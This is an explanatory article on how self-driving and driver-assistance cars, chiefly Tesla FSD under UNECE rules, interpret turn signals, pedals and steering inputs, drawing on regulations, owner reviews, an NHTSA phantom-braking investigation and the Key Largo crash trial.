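# When a Self-Driving Car Should Obey Its Driver: Turn Signals, Pedals, Steering and Learned Preferences

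## What a driver's input means while the car is driving

Many new cars can steer, accelerate and brake by themselves for long stretches of a journey while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. The turn signal, pedals and steering wheel still work during this time. When the driver uses one of them, the software has to interpret the input as a request to take back control, speed up briefly or change lanes, or as a slip of the foot. The right interpretation depends partly on the traffic and partly on who is responsible for the driving, which differs between cars that feel much the same to drive.

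### Levels of automation

The common terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body whose scale runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (a car that drives itself on all roads in all conditions). NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road-safety regulator, describes a Level 2 system as one that continuously helps with steering and speed at the same time, while the driver remains fully responsible for driving. A Level 3 system handles the whole driving task, but the driver must stay available to take over when the system can no longer operate. According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, a Level 2 user is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

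Legal liability also changes between Level 2 and Level 3. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the driver is responsible at Level 2, while the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. That is one reason Level 3 cars are still rare. BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 option in the 7 Series this year, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop its Level 3 option from the S-Class. But Ford and General Motors plan Level 3 cars for 2028, according to TimesLIVE's *Ford to offer its first hands-off driver-assistance system in 2028* (2026). Volkswagen has begun tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and plans deliveries for 2027, according to Lambert's *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (2026). For now, a driver who touches a control while the car is steering itself is almost always in a Level 2 car.

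Each system has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and conditions for which its makers designed it. The domain can be very narrow. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes vehicle rules that many countries apply, issued its first rules for a Level 3 system in *UN Regulation No 157* (2021). The original text allowed the system to run only at speeds up to 60 km/h, on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Level 2 domains are often wider, but Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), most of them engineers at Porsche, note in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* that simpler systems often fail to detect that they have left their domain, so the driver has to notice.

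Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a speed that the driver has chosen and slows down to keep a gap to the vehicle ahead. As Schwager and colleagues point out, it reacts only to that vehicle, so the driver has to brake if the car must give way to traffic from the side.

Automatic emergency braking does nothing on an ordinary drive and brakes by itself when it calculates that a collision is imminent. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 systems, defines a collision risk as imminent when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, cannot avert the collision. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) allows for crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking in cars at any level of automation. UNECE requires emergency braking in Level 2 cars and forbids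 the Level 2 system to suppress it once it has activated.

### Four kinds of input

Drivers direct these systems in four ways, which are easiest to tell apart by what the car does once the driver lets go.

A cancellation switches the system off until the driver engages it again. An everyday example is braking while on cruise control. After the driver brakes for traffic ahead and releases the pedal, the car does not return to its old speed. Under UNECE Regulation 171, if a driver brakes harder than the system was braking, speed assistance may not resume without a separate action by the driver.

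An override replaces part of the system's control for as long as it lasts. In a typical case recorded by Schwager and colleagues, a driver on a winding road found the car too slow in a bend, pressed the accelerator through it, and then left the speed to the system again. UNECE requires the system to resume control of the speed once the driver stops accelerating, up to whatever maximum currently applies, whereas after braking the car waits for instructions. This difference matters a good deal to the driver, but UNECE uses one term for both cases, "driver override", which covers any temporary intervention through the brake, transmission, accelerator or steering.

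A request asks the system for a manoeuvre, such as a lane change requested with the turn signal, which the system then carries out, delays or declines. If the lane change goes ahead, the system continues in the new lane; if it does not, the car stays in its lane and the driver can still steer across by hand. UNECE permits a driver-initiated manoeuvre only on an explicit command and only when it is safe. A system that starts a manoeuvre on its own must be designed to follow national traffic rules, but when the driver starts it, the system only assists and does not guarantee that the manoeuvre is legal. Tesla also plans a "point and go" function that lets the driver pick a spot on the screen for the car to drive to, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026).

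A setting is a preference that the driver states in advance, such as a set speed or a following distance. It stays in force until someone or something, such as a road sign, changes it. Under Regulation 171, when the speed limit falls below the current maximum speed, the maximum drops with it, though a carmaker may let the driver reject the change.

Any of these inputs counts as an intervention if the driver uses it to correct a system that is already running. Schwager and colleagues use the word for both a short takeover with a pedal and a small change to the set speed. They are right to include both, because a driver who finds the car too slow can use either.

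At Level 3, the same movements have less effect on their own. Under UNECE Regulation 157, a driver can switch the system off by braking or accelerating only while also holding the steering wheel. This precaution makes sense because the driver may not have been watching the road, and an accidental pedal press could otherwise switch the system off with nobody steering.

### How one car sorts its controls

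Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a useful example because many people drive with it and its controls fall into all four kinds. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, put the number of paying customers at 1.7 million in December 2026. Despite the name, Tesla classes FSD as a Level 2 system, according to *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) from the NTSB, the US crash investigator. Cameras around the car feed neural networks, which steer and set the speed on the way to a destination. On city streets and motorways, the system stops at lights, makes turns, drives through roundabouts, and changes lanes without waiting for the driver to confirm. A camera in the cabin checks that the driver is paying attention. Version 15 began to reach US cars in November 2026 and still requires the driver to watch the road at all times, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out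 in US* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, expects the first customer cars to join the company's Robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027.

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, lists three ways a driver can cancel the system: press the brake pedal, press the right scroll button on the steering wheel, or take over and steer. The chapter separately describes the turn signal as a way to indicate a "preference" for a lane change or turn, which makes it a request. The accelerator isn't on the cancelling list, but drivers can use it to "assist" a car that hesitates at a stop sign or traffic light, which fits an override. A speed profile, Tesla's name for a driving style that governs speed and how often the car changes lanes, is a setting, and the car keeps the driver's choice for the next drive.

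The hardware doesn't determine what these inputs mean. Rolling the right scroll button changes the speed profile, while pressing it starts the system or, if the system is already running, cancels it. Pressing the brake pedal during a drive ends FSD, but pressing it briefly in a parked car confirms that the driver wants FSD to start. Other carmakers could assign the controls differently and still comply with the rules. Regulation 171 requires only that braking end speed assistance, but in a Tesla it also ends steering assistance. UNECE also allows a system to stay active when the driver makes a small steering correction, such as to avoid a pothole. The same movement may therefore have a different result in another car.

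These kinds of input can overlap even within one car. Version 15 can slow down for speed cameras, and the driver can call off the slowdown by either pressing the accelerator or raising the speed profile, according to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Here an override and a change of setting have the same effect. Some actions, such as opening a door or unfastening the seat belt, also cancel FSD even though the driver may not have meant to.

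### Two ways to go wrong

A car can obey a mistaken or dangerous input. For example, a driver signals left without seeing the motorcycle alongside, and the car moves over, or a driver who wants to stop presses the accelerator, and the car speeds up. A car can also refuse a sound input, as when a driver sees a lorry closing fast from behind and presses the accelerator, but the software holds the car's speed because it has detected no reason to speed up.

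Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Software that waits for a firmer press, or for more evidence that the press makes sense, will filter out slips but also delay drivers who were right. Only better information about the road or the driver reduces both errors. The consequences also differ between controls. Wrongly declining a lane change may make the driver miss an exit, while wrongly ignoring the brake may kill someone, so a rule that suits the turn signal can be terrible for the pedals.

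Wrongful refusal is a particular concern at Level 2 because the driver's ability to correct the system is one of the safeguards on which its approval depends. UNECE acknowledges in Regulation 171 that such systems may fail to recognise some conditions and may not always follow every country's traffic rules, and it relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this. It therefore requires that a driver with a realistic reaction time be able to control the effects of anything the system does, including failing or switching itself off. One way to achieve this is to limit how strongly the system can steer.

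A pedal press does not show why the driver made it. Schwager and colleagues sort drivers' corrections by cause: the car has left its operational design domain, its map or sensor data are wrong, or the driver prefers another way of driving. Safety may depend on corrections of the first two kinds, while the third kind mostly affects comfort. Earlier research had found it hard to infer the reason from recorded vehicle data. The team therefore asked participants to state their reasons aloud after each intervention, but a car on the road has to respond before its driver could explain.

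Drivers can also create hazards themselves. UNECE defines controllability as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs, and it names the driver's own actions first among the possible causes of such a condition. It also warns that as a system improves, its driver is likely to trust it more and supervise it less closely. Regulation 171 sets time limits for responding to this inattention. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who looks away from the road within five seconds, and give a stronger warning with sound or vibration within three seconds more. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin to bring itself to a safe stop within another ten seconds, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away. UNECE acknowledges that this monitoring detects only physical signs. A driver who faces the road while thinking about something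 else may give the next input with a poor idea of the traffic. Tesla has made its attention monitoring less strict in the faster speed profiles of version 15.

Carmakers have begun to act on the possibility that the driver is wrong. According to Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving*, a 2026 update lets FSD turn itself on while a person is driving manually. It may do so if a collision is imminent and emergency braking may not be enough, if the driver is heavily distracted, or if the driver has cancelled FSD by accident. In the last case, the software has to judge whether the driver meant to cancel. Electrek objects that when the software is wrong, needless braking is jarring, but needlessly steering against a driver who has chosen to steer carries a different level of risk.

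## Turn signals: asking the car to change lanes

A driver who moves the turn-signal stalk while the car is steering itself both warns other road users of a lane change and asks the software to make it. There may be no gap to move into, so the car needs some freedom to wait or decline. People disagree about which reasons justify declining and what the car should tell the driver about them.

### From the stalk to the new lane

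Regulation 79, the UN's rule on steering equipment (UN, 2018), allows a car to steer into the next lane at the driver's command only on motorway-type roads with at least two lanes in the car's direction. The car must already be keeping itself in its lane, and the driver must be holding the steering wheel.

The procedure begins when the driver switches on the indicator. For the first second, the car may not move sideways. It may then move towards the lane marking, but its front wheel may not touch it until three seconds after the driver signalled, which gives others time to notice. Once the wheel touches the marking, a passenger car has less than five seconds to get its rear wheels across. Lane keeping then resumes, and the car switches the indicator off within another half second.

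If the target lane is not clear, the car can wait, but the system must abandon the lane change if the crossing has not begun within five seconds of the signal. It must also abandon it if it can no longer detect the lane markings, if the driver is not holding the wheel when the crossing is due to start, or if the driver switches off the indicator. It then has to alert the driver with a warning light and a sound or vibration, though the light is enough if the driver cancelled the lane change.

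Regulation 171, the newer rule for Level 2 systems, is more flexible about timing. It normally requires the car to signal for three seconds before crossing into the next lane, but lets it wait up to seven seconds for a gap, or longer where national traffic rules permit. A longer wait makes the lane change more likely to happen in busy traffic, but it also keeps the indicator flashing while people nearby cannot tell whether the car is still going to change lanes.

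At 100 km/h, a car covers about 83 metres during three seconds of signalling and up to 139 metres more during the crossing. A driver who signals 150 metres before an exit may therefore be asking too late for the car to finish the lane change, even on an empty motorway. The car can't cross much faster, because UN rules allow it to add only 1 metre per second squared of sideways acceleration, about a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, to what the bend in the road produces. The driver could still make the exit by steering manually.

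Tesla's FSD chooses its own lane changes and treats the driver's turn signal as a preference. Tesla warns that the signal may not cancel a lane change or turn already in progress, and tells drivers to use the steering wheel or another control instead. Regulation 79 is stricter, requiring that the driver be able to cancel the procedure with the indicator control at any time. That seems the better design, because a driver who asks for a lane change and then notices a motorcycle may well reach first for the turn signal.

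### How much room the car needs

The most common good reason to refuse is a vehicle coming up from behind in the target lane. Regulation 79 has a formula for the smallest acceptable distance to that vehicle at the moment the crossing starts. If *v* is the speed of the car changing lanes and *r* is the speed of the approaching vehicle, both in metres per second, the critical distance in metres is:

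(*r* − *v*) × 0.4 + (*r* − *v*)² ÷ (2 × 3) + *v* × 1

The UN assumes that the approaching driver starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the crossing starts and slows at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop. The first term is the distance the approaching vehicle gains on the car in front before it brakes, and the second is the distance it gains while slowing to that car's speed. The third is the gap that must remain, equal to the distance the front car travels in one second.

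Suppose the driver's car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) and another car is approaching from behind at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second). The difference is 8.3 metres per second, so the terms come to 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, about 43 metres in total. The lane change may go ahead if the other car is 60 metres back, but at 35 metres the driver's car must refuse, even if the driver insists.

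The formula caps the value it uses for the approaching vehicle's speed at 130 km/h. On a German motorway without a speed limit, a car may be approaching at 180 km/h. The formula would require a gap of about 119 metres without the cap, but a system that followed the rule exactly could pull out 43 metres ahead of that car. A driver who sees the fast car in the mirror and cancels the lane change is therefore correcting for a weakness in the formula.

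UNECE kept the same braking rate and one-second gap in Regulation 171, but made the reaction time depend on how well the car changing lanes has established that the approaching driver can see it. The reaction time is 0.4 seconds only if the car has detected the full width of the approaching vehicle for at least a second while moving towards the line. Otherwise it is 1.4 seconds, which increases the distance in the example from 43 to 51 metres.

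Some correct refusals will look like faults, because the driver will see an empty mirror and have no way to work out why the car refused. UN Regulation 79 requires the car's sensors to detect a vehicle at least 55 metres behind in the next lane, but a fast vehicle could be just beyond that. The regulation therefore sets a minimum speed for lane changes, which depends on the sensors' range. With a range of exactly 55 metres and traffic at up to 130 km/h, the minimum is about 85 km/h. Below that speed, the car may not move into a lane that appears empty, but it may move in ahead of a vehicle it has detected if the gap is large enough. At 80 km/h, it could pull out 50 metres in front of a vehicle doing 90 km/h, yet have to refuse when it detects nobody, because the detected vehicle would hold up anything faster behind it.

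A similar rule applies at the start of a drive: the system may not change lanes until it has detected at least one moving object beyond its declared range. This checks that the sensors can detect objects far enough away, but on a deserted road the first request may fail because there is no traffic to detect.

Drivers may also find the required gaps too large. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Germany once objected that the formula ignores how the vehicles' speeds change, and so requires gaps that do not usually occur in some traffic. Germany wanted to let manufacturers specify their own formulas as long as they kept the safety principle. GlobalAutoRegs records that another proposal replaced Germany's, and that an amendment in force since January 2022 added a tolerance to the test. Even when every car is doing 100 km/h, the 2018 formula requires 28 metres of clear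 road behind, and people often drive closer than that in dense traffic. A driver who is used to squeezing in will see the car turn down gaps they would have taken.

### A message to others and a command to the car

Before cars could change lanes on request, a driver could signal early to let others know about a turn without affecting how the car moved. When the same stalk is also used to request lane changes, signalling early can trigger one that the driver does not want.

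In *Modifying the meaning of turn signals*, a Tesla owner, airpor41, described a motorway exit near Portland, Oregon. Traffic in the rightmost lane had to exit, while traffic in the next lane could exit or continue. The owner wanted to exit from this second lane and would normally have signalled right several seconds ahead, as a courtesy to the drivers behind. But Navigate on Autopilot, an older Tesla feature for motorway driving, treated a right signal as a request to move into the rightmost lane. The owner tried signalling once, in light traffic, and the car moved halfway into that lane before swerving back, probably because the line between the lanes had become solid.

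Another forum member replied that the ambiguity already existed, since anyone behind a car signalling right in that lane must guess whether it is changing lanes or taking the exit. airpor41 accepted the point. It is fair, but a wrong guess matters more when the car itself makes it, because the car begins to steer, while a following driver can watch what happens and adjust. The example is also a single attempt on old software, so it shows how the two roles can conflict but not how often they do.

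The problem is harder on city streets, because Tesla lets drivers use the signal to request either a lane change or a turn. A driver approaching a junction who signals right may want to change lanes, turn onto the next street or turn onto the one after that. The planned route will often show which, but not when the driver is signalling because the route is wrong.

When a car declines a lane change, switching the indicator off keeps other road users from waiting for a move that is not coming. But the driver may still intend to change lanes, and if they steer across by hand without noticing that the indicator is off, the car changes lanes without warning. It would be safer to leave the driver's signal on for a few seconds after a refusal and show a notice on the dashboard, so that the driver can either take over or cancel.

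### One reviewer, two software versions

*Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.6 review* (2026), from the news site Teslarati, describes a test of FSD on local roads in July 2026. The car was in a lane that would end one block ahead, and the reviewer signalled left to move out of it. The car switched the signal off and stayed in the lane, and it did the same when the reviewer tried twice more. The only option left was a zipper merge, in which drivers use both lanes until one ends and then take turns. The reviewer, who was in no hurry and finds zipper merging inconsiderate, switched FSD off and drove the rest of the way home.

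The reviewer argues that if Tesla calls the system "Supervised", it should do what the supervisor tells it. The reviewer also compares the turn signal with the accelerator. FSD speeds up at once when the driver presses the accelerator, even if the software had set a lower speed, so the reviewer sees no reason for it to override a turn signal.

The comparison with the accelerator is weak because a driver who presses the accelerator is usually watching the road ahead and asking the car to go faster in its own lane. A lane change puts the car into space that someone else may be using, partly in the driver's blind spot. The argument from supervision is stronger because the reviewer concedes that the zipper merge might have been reasonable and even quicker, and objects that the choice belonged to the driver, who preferred to be polite and was willing to wait.

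About a week later, the same reviewer drove roughly 90 miles with the next version. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.7 early review* (2026), the car now obeyed the reviewer's turn signals for lane changes.

This is one person's experience, and the reviewer warned in July that other people's might differ. Neither review gives the number of requests or describes the traffic in the target lane, and the August drive did not repeat the test with a lane about to end. Tesla may have fixed the behaviour, or the lanes may have been emptier in August. The July refusals may not have been wrong, either. The reviewer mentions sitting through an extra cycle of the traffic lights, which suggests a queue that may have left no gap to move into. A driver can't tell from the driver's seat whether the car stayed in its lane because it had no room or because the software favoured that lane.

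### Refusing for safety and refusing by preference

A car should not obey every turn signal. The driver may have missed a motorcycle in the next lane, or may signal so late that the car would have to cross a solid line or cut in front of the barrier at an exit. The driver may also signal early for the second street on the right, and would not want the car to turn into the first. In all these cases, the driver would probably accept the reason for not obeying the signal if they heard it.

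The planner, the software that chooses the car's path, can also reject a lane change for reasons other than safety. Another lane may be moving faster, or the lane the driver wants may lead away from the destination. The planner may well be right. The map may show that the lane turns off in 300 metres, which a driver in an unfamiliar town would be glad to know. But if the driver still wants to change lanes, the usual harm is a few minutes' delay to the driver's own trip. The driver may also have reasons that aren't on any map, such as wanting to stay behind a friend's car or, as in the July review, disliking a certain way of merging. Software that had learned such habits would need fewer corrections, but some drivers would still want something different on a given day.

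Repeated signals help to tell these cases apart. If the car refused because a vehicle is 30 metres behind, it should refuse again, because a second signal does not widen the gap. But if it refused because its planner rated the current lane higher, a second signal within a few seconds is strong evidence that the driver meant the first one and disagrees with the planner's choice. A sensible rule would let the car refuse once on such grounds, perhaps with a message that the lane leaves the route, and then require it to obey a repeated signal as soon as the lane is clear. By that standard, if the left lane in the July review had a safe gap, the second and third cancellations were harder to justify than the first.

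The UN rules draw part of this distinction. Regulation 79 makes a car abandon a requested lane change for reasons involving traffic, sensors, lane markings, timing or the driver's own actions, but not because another route would be better. However, neither regulation requires the car to carry out every safe request. UNECE specifies when a car may start a requested manoeuvre, and manufacturers can design their cars to refuse more often.

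### Who proposes the lane change

How much the driver's signal counts also depends on whether the driver or the system initiates the manoeuvre. Regulation 171 distinguishes driver-initiated manoeuvres, which the driver commands unprompted, from driver-confirmed ones, which the system proposes and the driver approves. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car tells the driver what it is about to do and proceeds unless the driver objects.

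Under the 2024 text, the car may propose a driver-confirmed manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason. Even after the driver agrees, the car may not start it if something is in the way, the reason no longer exists, or the system was not designed for conditions in the new lane. UNECE's rules on traffic from behind are also stricter when the car proposes the manoeuvre. The system must then aim not to make an approaching vehicle brake unless the traffic situation requires it. If it detects no vehicle, it must allow for an unseen one travelling 10 per cent above the speed limit, up to 130 km/h. When the driver requests the manoeuvre, it need only allow for one travelling at the limit. This slightly smaller safety margin may reflect a presumption that a driver who asks unprompted has already looked.

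UNECE left the requirements for system-initiated manoeuvres almost blank in 2024 and filled them in the following year. The amended regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) allows these manoeuvres only on motorways and only while the system still requires the driver's hands on the wheel. The driver must have enough time to reject the manoeuvre and an easy way to do it. After a rejection, the system may not start the same manoeuvre again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent. A driver's refusal therefore carries more weight than a driver's approval, which is reasonable when staying in the lane is the safe default but less so when the lane is about to end.

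The amended text also separates informing the driver from signalling to other road users. The car must show the driver a visual message about a manoeuvre it is proposing or about to start, and flashing the indicators does not count as that message.

The United States does not apply these regulations, and FSD there changes lanes by itself on ordinary streets as well as motorways. Europe may move in that direction. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises further amendments that would permit system-initiated manoeuvres off the motorway, and also during hands-off driving. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles sent the proposal to a vote in June 2026. At its January meeting, China's representative had asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group did not answer the question, but replied that each version added new uses and was not meant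 to fix safety faults in the previous one. Norway's representative worried that the extensions would bring these systems too close to automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that Norway's expert also asked in May what safety benefit would come from a new category of "highway-like" roads.

A right to reject a lane change is only useful to a driver who is paying attention to the traffic. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, doubts that drivers will be. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) argues that attention fades as systems improve and that cameras cannot detect a wandering mind, and UNECE acknowledges both problems. The objection is stronger against lane changes the car initiates than against those the driver requests. A driver who uses the turn signal has shown at least some interest in the next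 lane, while one who lets an announced manoeuvre go ahead may not have noticed it.

### What a silent refusal costs

When a car drops a lane-change request without explanation, it first misleads other road users. Someone in the left lane who slowed to make room sees the signal stop, closes the gap, and then sees the signal start again. In the July review, this could have happened three times within a block. Meanwhile, the driver who made the request is watching the indicator to see whether it will stay on, when checking the mirrors is more important.

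Drivers may also give up on the system. The July reviewer, who otherwise used FSD nearly every day, gave up on it for the rest of the trip. Going back to manual driving is not dangerous in itself, but the driver may take over at a bad time, when the lane is ending and they are annoyed.

The UN rules would prevent some of this, because both regulations require the car to clearly inform the driver when it abandons a lane change, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. They do not require it to give the reason, so the driver may not know whether there is a car in the blind spot or the planner rated the current lane higher. The display could show the reason in a few words, such as "vehicle behind" or "lane leaves route", since the software must already have registered which condition stopped the lane change.

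The reason for a refusal matters most when the driver decides what to do next, because the driver can still steer into the other lane by hand. That is fine if the planner simply ranked the current lane higher, but it could be fatal if the car has detected a motorcycle that the driver hasn't. A driver whose car often refuses for no visible reason will learn to assume that refusals have nothing to do with safety, and is then more likely to steer across when the lane is occupied.

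## The accelerator: adding speed over the system's judgement

Cars that sometimes ignore a turn signal will almost always obey the accelerator. This is useful when the software is too cautious, but it also lets a driver reach speeds at which the software can't keep the car on the road. In two fatal crashes, in Florida in 2019 and in Texas in 2026, the driver of a Tesla had a foot on the accelerator after switching on the car's assistance system.

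### What the driver takes over

Adaptive cruise control is the simplest case, because it controls only the speed. Suppose a car using it is following a lorry at 85 km/h, 40 metres behind, and the driver accelerates to 95 km/h to overtake. The software would slow the car to protect the gap, but the driver's input overrides it. After five seconds at the higher speed, the gap has shrunk to about 26 metres. If the driver then lifts off because the next lane is still full, the system resumes control with a harder task than before, because the car is now faster than the lorry and too close to it.

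The brake cancels the system instead, because a driver who brakes has often seen something that the software missed. A system that resumed by itself could accelerate back towards it. When a system resumes after the driver releases the accelerator, the car usually slows down, which is safer, although it may surprise someone following closely.

Pressing the accelerator in FSD gives the driver control of the speed, while FSD still controls the steering, the turns and the destination, according to a Texas investigator quoted in Covering Katy News' *Tesla Driver Charged With Manslaughter After Fatal Crash Into Katy Home*. Tesla tells owners to use the pedal when they want to raise the speed manually, and warns them that they are responsible for the speed whether or not the system is on.

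Speed and steering are hard to separate in a turn, though. The sideways acceleration that a turn requires is the square of the speed divided by the radius. A left turn with a radius of 10 metres requires about 2 metres per second squared at 10 mph, which is comfortable. At 20 mph it requires about 8, close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. A driver who adds 10 mph at the wrong moment may therefore leave the software steering through a turn that the car can no longer make.

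### When the driver knows better

The most common reason to press the accelerator is that the car is hesitating at a junction. It may sit at a stop sign with nothing coming, or creep forward and stop where it blocks other traffic. Tesla warns owners never to assume they can predict where FSD will stop or continue, and leaves the driver to decide which is right. The driver therefore needs a quick way to make the car go. If the car has stopped halfway across a junction, switching the system off and starting again may take too long.

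Speed also matters when joining or overtaking other traffic, where caution is not clearly safer. A car that enters a motorway at 80 km/h among vehicles doing 110 forces others to brake. The driver can also often see that a gap will close before the software uses it.

In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) recorded when one driver overrode adaptive cruise control while overtaking. The driver, who had commuted by motorway for eight years, took a Renault Austral on three round trips along a French motorway in light traffic. On the first trip the driver had to leave the pedals alone, on the second the cruise control was off, and on the third the driver could press the accelerator whenever the car seemed too slow. The three trips included 223 overtakes. On the third trip, the driver tended to press the accelerator when the car was close behind a slower vehicle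 and well below its target speed.

The driver had what Xu and colleagues call a dynamic driving style, and a calmer driver might have waited. The pattern is still informative because a car stuck behind a lorry needs to gain speed quickly to overtake, and cruise control designed for an average driver gains it slowly. But the presses were concentrated at short gaps, where the system's braking matters most if the driver has misjudged the manoeuvre.

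### Braking for no visible reason

Drivers also use the accelerator to correct phantom braking, when a car brakes although the road is clear. In February 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022, covering FSD, Tesla's older Autopilot system and its adaptive cruise control. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, the typical complaint described a car at motorway speed losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers reported sunny weather and shadows on the road.

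Drivers typically responded by pressing the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions. Tesla had released software updates in February and March 2022 to address the braking, and reports to NHTSA fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but it said the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists, and it can act again.

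The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than the fall in reports suggests. NHTSA noted that complaints rose around a recall, the opening of the investigation and related news coverage, so some of the later decline may be due to fading publicity. The absence of collisions is still reassuring, given that the investigation gathered 1,182 complaints to the agency and more than 25,000 reports from Tesla.

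A rough calculation suggests why such braking seldom causes a crash. Losing 15 mph in two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop. If the driver behind is 30 metres back and does nothing, the cars touch about five and a half seconds after the braking starts. That leaves time for the driver behind to react, or for the driver in front to restore the speed. At a gap of 10 metres, the cars touch after only about two and a half seconds.

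The drivers' presses on the accelerator may have helped to keep the hazard low. The investigation can't show how many collisions would have followed if the cars had ignored the presses and kept slowing down. It does show a basic problem with letting the software judge whether a press is safe. If the car brakes because it has mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, the same mistake will make the driver's press look dangerous, and the car will ignore it even though the driver is right.

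A second kind of sensor could help a car judge whether it or the driver has misread the road. Tesla switched these cars from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, and NHTSA found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data matched that change. A car that relies only on cameras has less independent evidence for that judgement.

### Accelerating without the system's braking

The accelerator can override unneeded braking only if the system stops braking while the driver presses the pedal. That removes a protection the driver may have come to rely on. Someone who thinks of the car as driving itself may assume that a light press adds a little speed while the car keeps watching for obstacles and braking for them.

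Tesla's cruise control has an alert for this situation. Tessie's *APP_w356_driverOverriding*, an entry in a third-party catalogue of Tesla alerts, records the message as "Cruise control will not brake", with a note that the driver is pressing the accelerator. The alert appears only after the driver has held the pedal for at least ten seconds, and a car at 70 mph travels more than 300 metres in that time. Tessie classes the alert as extremely rare, which suggests that most presses end before it appears. The entry does not mention FSD, so FSD's alerts may work differently.

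In the cars that NHTSA investigated, automatic emergency braking is a separate system that monitors the road even when cruise control and FSD are off, and it sounds and displays a warning when it intervenes. But it is designed for the last moments before a collision, and the driver's input can affect whether it intervenes. A driver who presses the accelerator therefore gives up the early, gentle braking that would normally prevent such an emergency.

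The car could suspend its braking without suspending its warnings. If it detects a stationary vehicle ahead while the driver is accelerating, it could sound an alarm immediately and still obey the pedal. A false alarm would be annoying, but the driver would stay in control. The warning matters most when the driver is pressing the accelerator without looking at the road, as happened in Key Largo.

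### Key Largo, 2019

A man was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles home from work in Florida with Autopilot on. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Tesla's instructions warned drivers to use Autopilot only on divided, limited-access highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. He was using it on a two-lane road in Key Largo. While on hold with an airline, he dropped his phone and looked for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side, killing a 22-year-old woman standing next to it and seriously injuring her boyfriend.

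Data from the car showed that the driver had pressed the accelerator enough to override the cruise control and reach 62 mph, 17 mph over the limit, Claims Journal reported from the trial. He remembered the road surface changing under the tyres and "jamming on the brakes", but by then the car was leaving the road.

The victims' side sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In August 2025, after a three-week trial, a federal jury in Miami put 67 per cent of the fault on the driver and 33 per cent on Tesla. It ordered the company to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in all. The driver, who had settled confidentially with the dead woman's family in 2021, was not a defendant at the trial.

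Tesla argued that the driver was entirely to blame. Its lawyers described an aggressive driver with a history of speeding who took his eyes off the road despite the warnings in the manual, and said that no driver-assistance technology on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The override supports this defence. The driver had replaced the system's choice of speed with his own, so Tesla could argue that its cruise control was not responsible for the car going through the junction at 62 mph.

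The plaintiffs blamed the same behaviour on Tesla's design and publicity, arguing that Autopilot encouraged complacency and that Tesla and Musk had made drivers overconfident by overstating its abilities. The driver's testimony helped both sides. He told the jury he knew he was completely responsible for operating the car, but had expected Autopilot to assist him if he made a mistake, and felt that it had failed him. He had settled four years earlier, so he had less reason to shift the blame than if he had been a defendant.

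The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to present two main theories of defective design to the jury: that drivers could switch Autopilot on outside its operational design domain, and that it did too little to make them pay attention. The driver had received 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car, including one on the day of the crash. After a strikeout, Autopilot stayed off only until the driver put the car in park and back into drive. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a longer wait would have prevented the crash.

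A jury could accept both theories and still think that a car should speed up whenever its driver presses the accelerator. The verdict is therefore weak evidence that obeying the pedal was a defect. It does show that a manufacturer can still be held responsible after a driver overrides the system, if other parts of the design made the driver's mistake more likely.

Tesla's current penalties are stricter, but some such drivers might still avoid suspension. In one version of its manual, five strikeouts lead to a week's suspension, but the car removes a strikeout after three and a half days without another. Twenty-three strikeouts spread evenly over three months would come about four days apart, so they would never add up to five. A driver who collected several in one week would lose access to the system.

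It is less certain what would have happened if the driver had not pressed the accelerator. If cruise control had held the car to the 45 mph limit, the car would have entered the junction with about half as much kinetic energy. But Autopilot was not designed for roads with stop signs, so the car might well have driven through this one anyway. In that case, pressing the accelerator made the collision worse but did not cause the car to miss the sign.

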